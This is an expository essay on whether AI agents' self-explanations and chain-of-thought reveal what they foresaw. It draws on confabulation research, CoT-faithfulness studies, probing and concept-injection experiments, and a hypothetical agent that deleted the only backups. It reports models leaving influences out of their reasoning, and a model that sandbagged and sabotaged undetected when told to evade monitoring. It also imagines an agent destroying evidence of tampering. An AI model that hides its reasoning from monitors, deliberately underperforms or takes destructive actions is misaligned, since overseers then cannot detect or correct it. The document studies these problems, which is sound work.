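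These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. The study is therefore more useful for showing how to test for access than for estimating how much access people have.

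The results also can't show which students were wrong about their reasons. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after learning the word pair didn't need the cue. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the real reason.

### Explaining a choice that you didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individuals gave reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

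Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including those they identified in interviews afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman.

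The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had no active research programme behind it.

The experiment doesn't show that people invent all their reasons. Some participants remembered something from when they chose, because they gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Others may have looked at the photograph in their hand and answered the easier question of what was attractive about it. Johansson and colleagues said that their experiment didn't settle what mechanism was at work.

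In split-brain patients, the speaker's lack of access has a known physical cause. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres, usually to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere normally controls speech. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, presumably for the snow.

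When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. W. W. Norton's *The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization* explains that only the right hemisphere had processed the snow scene, so the hemisphere that produced the answer had no information about the real cause. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* gives another example, in which a patient gets up after the instruction "Walk" reaches only his right hemisphere. If asked why, he says he is going to get a Coke, rather than saying he doesn't know.

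These patients show that a speaker can know nothing about the cause of an action and still give a sensible explanation with no sign of doubt. Because such patients are rare, they can't tell us how often people with intact brains confabulate. The engineer who switches models is in a similar position to Gazzaniga, because the model that answers has access to what happened but played no part in producing it.

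### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the content of thought from the process that produces it. They accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and what they currently feel, and that they know their own plans better than observers do. A person may also know privately whether he was pursuing a particular intention.

One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said that he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson were sure that he had pictured the monkeys, but they doubted that this was how he had solved the problem.

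*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reassessment of the stocking study, argues that people who use the study to dismiss introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that she thought the right-hand stockings looked finer, even though she can't tell that their position made her think so.

The engineer can ask about content ("Did you see that the folder held backups?") or about a cause ("What made you choose that folder?"). Questions about what the agent expected are about content. Aims are harder to classify, because on Bentham's account an agent intends a result only if the prospect of it helped cause the act. A person can correctly report having had a goal in mind but be wrong that it led him to act. If agents resemble people in this respect, which has to be tested, we should trust their reports of what they expected somewhat more than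 their reports of what they aimed at.

Delay also affects agents differently from people. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as they forgot what had been in front of them. Waiting has no such effect on an agent whose transcript stays the same, but the agent loses information when its harness trims the transcript.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

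Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the computation it is supposed to describe. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They asked it to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly replied 95.

They then traced which features had contributed to the answer. Features are patterns in a model's activations that respond to particular things, such as a number ending in 6. They found two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

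The researchers also checked that the table affects the model's output. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted a year in an academic citation, where the sum came from the journal's volume number and founding date. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is partly right, since the model did handle the last digits separately, but the researchers found no carrying step. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them in a different way. Its answer therefore seems to come from general knowledge about addition.

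Claude's account of its own arithmetic shows that a model can give a clear, conventional explanation of its working that doesn't match what happened inside it. But the example is one sum by one small model that is now old, and it concerns a kind of process that people can't report either. Nisbett and Wilson mention that people asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say it just came to them. Claude's failure to describe its arithmetic therefore doesn't show that an agent couldn't report having noticed the backups.

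### Why a correct answer is not enough

Claude could also have been right by luck. If the model had carried the 1, it might have given the same explanation, drawn from the same textbooks. That report would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have been *introspection*, which means reporting an internal state by drawing on the state itself, without inferring it from visible text or general knowledge.

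Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard. A correct report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. By that standard, the participants' very accurate reports about intelligence were not evidence of awareness, because the observers guessed just as accurately.

The same reasoning shows how much the engineer can learn from "I did not know." Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent knew about the backups and that it didn't. Suppose also that an agent that didn't know would say so 95% of the time, but one that did know would still deny it 80% of the time, because a denial fits the transcript and sounds better. After hearing the denial, she should put the probability that the agent didn't know at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, which is barely higher than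 before. If an agent that knew would deny it only 10% of the time, the probability would be about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of the answer depends on how often the agent would give it if it were false, which the engineer can't find out by reading the answer more carefully.

The engineer could show the transcript to a colleague, or to another model, and ask why the agent deleted the folder. If they also answer "because it was the biggest", the agent's answer may still be true, but it isn't evidence of privileged access. The agreement doesn't prove that the agent lacks such access either, because the agent can't do better than an observer who is already right. Tests for privileged access therefore need cases where the obvious guess is wrong. For instance, if an agent tends to delete whichever folder comes last in the list, as the shoppers tended to pick the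 last pair of stockings, the engineer could check whether the agent mentions the order more often than her colleague does.

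## Does the reasoning written before an action show what the agent foresaw?

When an agent writes a chain of thought before it acts, the engineer doesn't have to depend on its answer afterwards. Suppose the disk agent listed the contents of the archive folder, where the file names showed that it held database backups, and found no copies on the other servers. It then wrote some reasoning and deleted the folder. The reasoning might have looked like this:

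> The disk is 97% full. The largest folder is archive, at 400 GB. It holds the database backups, and there are no copies on the other servers. Removing it frees enough space, so I'll delete it.

Or it might have looked like this:

> The disk is 97% full. The largest folder is archive, at 400 GB. Nothing in it has changed today. Removing it frees enough space, so I'll delete it.

Either trace is better evidence of what the agent foresaw than a later answer, because neither the loss nor the engineer's anger could have influenced it. Unlike a later explanation, the reasoning can also help cause the deletion, since the model reads it when writing the delete command.

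Reasoning written before an action can still be inaccurate. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how closely a stated reason matches what produced the action. A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the model, or because the action was already determined before the model started writing and the text only justifies it.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning omits influences on its answer by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and co-authors did this in 2023 with prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features systematically influenced the models, which never mentioned them in their reasoning.

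In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor believed the answer was correct, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key obtained through unauthorised access.

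In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. Claude found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

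The share of traces counted as faithful depends heavily on how they are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in two other ways. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% as faithful, and a search followed by a panel of three language models counted 82.6%. The results differed most for the professor's opinion, where the phrase search counted 96.8% as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on what the professor thought.

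A mention is the more relevant standard for foresight, because the engineer wants to know whether the agent had registered that the folder held the only backups, not whether that was its reason for deleting it. The models look somewhat better by this standard, although the phrase search still found no mention in about a quarter of the traces. It found one in 97.5% of the traces from Qwen3.5-27B but only 26.5% of those from Seed-1.6-Flash, so a missing mention may mean much more for one model than for another.

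Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rough keyword search. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt only asked them to select an option, and short answers leave most things out. Either way, an engineer who reads only an agent's final message will miss much of what it wrote beforehand.

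### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. They say a trace that leaves out an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a network computes.

To separate the two, they generated 128 responses to each question and examined those that followed the hint. A model that omits a hint only for brevity should mention it in some of its other responses. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside the answer, generating more responses made little difference. They also found that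 a hint could change the answer partly through the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

The engineer could use the same technique on the silent trace by restoring the transcript to the point just before the agent began reasoning and generating the reasoning fifty times. If thirty of the new traces mention the backups, the model could easily have noticed them from what it had read, although that wouldn't prove that it did so in the run that deleted the folder. If none mention them, it becomes more plausible, but not certain, that the model was unaware of the backups. The metadata hints influenced answers yet stayed out of the reasoning however many attempts the researchers made.

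### When the information comes from a tool

In these experiments the hint was part of the question, whereas the disk agent learned about the backups by listing files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 models about contested topics, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's preferences. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

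The researchers looked at answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the model had written that it would tailor its answer. All 15 models did this less often when the information came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

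A file listing is a tool result, and the agent has to infer from it that the company is about to lose its backups. So the disk agent is in the situation where these models wrote down the least. The comparison isn't exact, because recording a decision to tailor an answer is a stricter requirement than mentioning a fact. Some answers may also have matched the user's preference by chance, since each question had only two sides.

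### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Researchers can sometimes predict what a model will do before it has written any reasoning. They use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models various requests and sets of tools, and trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. Given only activations from before the first word of reasoning in two cases, one where the model later called a tool and one where it didn't, the best probes could tell which was which more than 90% of the time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that upcoming tool calls are easy to predict from activations.

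Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried *steering*, adding a vector to a model's activations to see how its output changes. At the strongest setting, steering the models towards or away from a tool call changed what they did in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction. A vector from an unrelated task never changed what they did.

The models often wrote reasoning that justified the change. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the user might want the song and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

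These results don't show that the decision always comes before the reasoning. The request and the available tools often determine whether a tool call makes sense, so the probe may partly have detected those. The researchers also kept steering the model while it reasoned, so it is hard to tell what was decided beforehand. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of AI systems that can abstain from acting, probes instead showed the decision forming late in the chain of thought. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that probes can locate a point partway through the reasoning after which the remaining text may not affect the answer.

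If the disk agent decided on the deletion early, then "Removing it frees enough space" may be a justification rather than the real reason. But even in that case, the agent wrote the line about the backups before running the command, so it had registered the loss by the time it acted.

An early decision gives more reason to doubt lines that make the action look safe than lines that count against it. When Esakkiraja and colleagues classified the steered reasoning, one category was responses that invent facts or intentions to support the choice. If the agent had written "These are probably old downloads", the line might have been such an invention, so it would be weaker evidence of what the agent believed than an admission that the files were backups.

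### Easy and hard tasks

How much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with task difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put a mistake in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, the model had probably followed the corrupted text.

| Type of question | Accuracy of Gemma-2-9B without interference | Wrong answers after a planted mistake |
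|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted mistakes differed between the mathematics questions and the others, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems. The model then gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. They found a similar pattern in a Llama model, but a weaker one in a small model trained specifically for reasoning. A model that recovers from a mistake hasn't necessarily ignored its written reasoning, since it may have silently corrected an obvious slip.

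Much larger models show the same difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a reader could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote.

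To foresee the loss of the backups, the agent only has to combine three facts: the folder holds the backups, there are no other copies, and the command deletes everything in the folder. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best current models can reliably follow five or six linked steps without writing any reasoning. But in a benchmark question models are told to follow the steps, while an agent asked for disk space isn't told to think about backups. The agent could therefore have foreseen the loss without writing about it, but it may not have.

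### Why a mention counts for more than silence

If an agent writes that it is about to delete the only backups, that is strong evidence that it was aware they would be lost, because an agent that didn't know about the backups would have little reason to write this. Leaving it out is only weak evidence that the agent was unaware, since an agent that knew may have several reasons not to write it down.

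Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent foresaw the loss. Suppose also that an agent that didn't foresee the loss would write about it anyway 1% of the time.

| How often an agent that foresaw the loss would write it down | Probability that it foresaw the loss if it wrote about it | Probability that it foresaw the loss if it didn't |
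|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 5% |
| 70% | 99% | 23% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |

If agents nearly always write down what they foresee, a consequence's absence from the trace is evidence that the agent didn't foresee it. The engineer learns almost nothing from its absence if agents write down what they foresee only a fifth of the time, but a mention is still close to conclusive evidence that the agent foresaw it.

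The disk agent may well be near the bottom of the table, because the inference is easy and the information came from a tool. Not caring about the backups could make it even less likely to mention their loss. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because models mention things that get in their way and pass over things that don't. An agent that cared about the backups would have to deal with their loss before deleting the folder, perhaps by looking for somewhere to copy them. An agent that foresaw the loss and didn't mind would have no such problem to work through, so it might be the most likely to leave the loss out.

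### What a mention leaves open

The trace that mentions the backups would show fairly well that the agent foresaw their loss, but not whether it wanted them gone or merely tolerated losing them. Even a line that gives the loss as a reason, such as "With these gone, nobody can restore the old records", wouldn't prove that the loss was the agent's aim, because a model can write a reason for an action that had a different cause, as the Baby Shark example shows.

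A mention can also be too tentative to show foresight. Suppose the agent had written, "This could be old downloads, a cache or possibly backups." That shows the possibility came up, but not that the agent thought it likely. Models are also trained on many instructions that warn people to check their backups before deleting anything, and may repeat the warning out of habit. If agents that didn't expect the loss wrote such lines 10% of the time instead of 1%, then in the bottom row of the table, a mention would raise the probability of foresight to only 67%.

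If the agent checks for other copies after writing the line, it probably gave the possibility some weight. Changes of direction are also informative. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's belief about the answer. So "Wait, these might be the only backups" is probably better evidence that the agent took the possibility into account than the same possibility halfway down a list.

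If the agent mentions the backups and carries on as though they didn't matter, it's harder to tell how much they affected its decision. In 883 of Young's cases, the panel method counted the trace as acknowledging the professor's opinion, but Claude judged that the reasoning didn't rely on it. In all of them, the model had switched to the professor's answer. So a model can be influenced by something it mentions but appears to give no weight.

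### Will written reasoning stay informative?

Developers still read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that an outside observer is less able to detect what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is "less likely to include incriminating information" there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

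OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the fall in monitorability seems broader. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability across most output lengths.

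The case for relying on written reasoning is that agents need it for difficult work. Jia and Mu's planted mistakes, Boppana and colleagues' probes, and OpenAI's view that evasion is mostly a problem on easier tasks all support this. An agent that altered customer records and then planned to destroy every copy that could expose it might have to work out where the copies were, in what order to delete them and who would notice, which would be hard to do without writing any of it down. Accepting a side effect takes no planning, so a long trace with no sign of a scheme is better evidence that the agent had no elaborate aim than that it didn't foresee a side effect.

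Written reasoning may not show what the agent foresaw, because training can make it a poor guide to what the model does. Developers often reward a model for getting the right result, and the model can earn that reward without mentioning how it got there. Young reports that when Chen and co-authors trained models this way and the models learned to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Penalising incriminating reasoning could make this worse, because a model could learn to omit the sentence about the backups and still delete them. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for Astra's lower monitorability, so it isn't evidence that this has already happened.

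New designs could also move more of the reasoning out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces each piece of text. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

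If models write down less of what they expect, more agents that foresaw damage will leave reasoning that doesn't mention it. A plain statement that the folder held the only backups would still be strong evidence that the agent knew this, because an agent with more control over its reasoning would have little to gain by adding it. A line such as "These look like old downloads" would deserve more suspicion than it does now.

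## Can language models observe their own internal states?

An agent that foresaw the loss of the backups may have written nothing about it, but its activations could still contain some trace of what it foresaw. If the agent could read that trace, the engineer could learn about it by asking. But it is hard to tell a report of an internal state from a good guess. Psychologists can't place a chosen thought in someone's head to test this, but researchers can do something similar with a language model by adding a known pattern to its activations and seeing whether its account of itself changes.

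### Four criteria for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if the description meets four criteria.

The description has to be *accurate*. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 fails this requirement, as does a model's claim to know something it doesn't.

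It also has to be *grounded*, meaning that the state it describes helped cause it, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned to say so in training, not by inspecting itself. The disk agent's "I took the folder for old downloads" could be true but ungrounded if the agent would have said the same thing had it recognised the backups.

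The state must influence the description *internally*, rather than through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model towards some concept, and after writing a few sentences about it, the model remarks that it seems obsessed. Anyone reading those sentences could have made the same remark. By this criterion, an agent that rereads its own line about the backups and then says it knew about them isn't introspecting, although its report may still be enough for the engineer.

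Finally, the model needs a *metacognitive representation* of the state, meaning that it registers the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The sentence is accurate and depends on the stimulation by an internal route, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself before finishing it.

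Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown metacognitive representations directly. Lindsey looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that a model can't answer just from an impulse to say a particular word. For example, an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself make the model say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which changes the activations and passes them on. *Concept injection* means adding the vector for a known concept to the activations at some layer, then asking the model what it notices about its own state. For the concept "bread", the procedure runs as follows:

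1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread."
2. Record them for many other words and subtract the average. The remainder is a vector for bread in particular, without whatever the requests have in common.
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
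4. On the injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at one layer while the model reads the end of the question and writes its answer.

The question is worded the same with or without an injection, so the model can't tell from the wording whether there was one. Lindsey ran this test with 50 random words and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because once the model has written "bread", it can read the word in its own output.

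### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. These were the most capable Claude models in the study, though all the Claude models tested are now old. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

Success depended on the settings. In Opus 4.1, it peaked sharply when the concept was injected at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes detected the concept only after it had started talking about it. In one answer, it was denying any injection when it produced the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and it then reversed its answer.

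If the injection was too weak, the model usually denied detecting it. If it was too strong, the concept dominated its response. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model claimed that there was a faint speck of dust. Even at moderate strengths, an injection could affect the response without the model detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

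Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model say "yes" to everything by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". This did not increase "yes" answers. An injected concept might also make the model more likely to talk about that concept, with claiming to detect a thought being one way to do so. When the prompt also invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

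Leaving out a description of the kind of internal event to look for did make a large difference. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. An engineer who asks an agent why it deleted a folder leaves out that description too.

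In its successful answers, Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intrusive or out of place, but Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated. The experiment can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept.

A model's report that a concept was injected is much stronger evidence than its failure to report one, as with mentions and omissions in a chain of thought. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has injected a concept, and the model detects 20% of injections. Having no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. If the model reports an injection, the probability that there was one rises to at least 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 45%.

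### Predicting one's own behaviour

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses only behaviour to test whether a model has privileged access to its own states. A model with such access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if both were trained on the same examples of that behaviour.

In one test, the researchers asked a model to suppose that somebody had given it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country, and to predict the second character of its response. If the model would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The researchers didn't let models write any reasoning first. They gave each model further training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples, and tested them all on new types of task.

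After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

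The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of its answer, for example, it may work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then extract the letter.

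This would explain why the advantage disappears with longer outputs. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A network can't run through a whole story internally before it produces its next word.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reports that Song and co-authors (2025) found no privileged access when they questioned models about their understanding of language. This finding and that of Binder and colleagues can both be true, because Binder and colleagues chose tasks on which models respond differently from one another, such as continuing a list of animals, and trained the models to predict their own responses. Before that training, their models were also poor at predicting themselves.

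### What else could explain the successes?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that researchers have claimed more than their experiments show. It sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which rules out any test that somebody could pass using the input alone. The second is *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from a representation about the model's other representations, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". This is close to Lindsey's demand for a metacognitive representation.

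Accurate reports don't establish that a model performs second-order computation. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect injections reliably without monitoring anything as a state of its own. They think self-prediction has a similar limitation, because a model could simulate its answer to a question without representing any fact about its own processing.

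They first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Ji-An and co-authors had a model read short statements about people's behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried," and sorted the statements into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it had knowledge of its own activations.

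But the groups also corresponded to something visible in the text, such as whether the person had done something wrong. When Singh and colleagues broke this connection by defining the groups with randomly shuffled labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. In another version of the task, simple classifiers given only the input matched or outperformed the model.

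They found the same problem in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France might read a claim that the capital is Rome. The researchers measured from the model's activations how strongly each answer was represented, and asked the model to predict the measurements. Gemma-3-27B's predictions for the true answer were right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the input representations of the country and the false answer was right 57% of the time.

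Concept injection avoids this objection because the input stays the same. However, in the original experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "something about my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials to separate the two claims. In these trials, only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept and related everything to it. A model that detects alterations to its activations should not report an alteration on these trials.

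The original result held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which anyone can download. Both models often detected real injections and rarely reported one when nothing had been changed. But they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the altered-activations option, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The original result also largely held for Gemma-3-27B, which then failed to tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues report that four models often make this mistake, but their main results show it most clearly for Llama and Qwen. They couldn't test Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

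The experiment shows that a model may correctly answer "yes" only because something seemed odd, but it doesn't show that the models observed nothing about themselves. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably changes a model's activations too, so a model that reports an injected thought about bread could be right about the state but wrong about its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might genuinely monitor its states without being able to identify their source. The engineer cares less about the source of a state than its content, because she wants to know whether the agent was thinking about the backups.

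According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept. Similarly, the disk agent might report that something had seemed strange without being able to say that it concerned the backups.

The Claude results only partly fit this description. On about a fifth of trials, Opus 4.1 named the right concept, so it did more than sense an anomaly. But when Lindsey reversed the direction of the vectors, which left them with no obvious meaning, the model still detected many injections. It then named concepts such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made these up. So a model may sometimes detect a real disturbance but make up its content.

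Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a Qwen model identified some injected concepts much more reliably than others. They injected a concept early in a conversation, then asked the model to pick it from a list of nine. It identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". These figures are for the most favourable of 24 prompts, and the researchers took them from a layer near the end of the network, not from the model's answers.

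### What happens inside the network

If two mechanisms would produce the same answers, researchers have to examine how the network produces those answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task for this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The model reads a text with ten labeled words. The researchers either inject a concept into the activations at one of those words or inject nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none".

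A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help the model choose the right word from the ten options in this task, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The score depends only on the first thing the model would output, so the model couldn't work out the answer from its own text.

| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
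| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in preliminary tests, so these averages show the models at their best. Accuracy also depended on how the words were labelled. When the words' digit labels were in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the runs without an injection.

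The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produced the answers, focusing on *attention heads*, components that draw information from selected earlier parts of the text. In each model, a group of 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which word it named.

To test this, they copied the heads' outputs from one run into another. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model was much more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads carried information about where the injection was. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' word only 3% to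 5% of the time.

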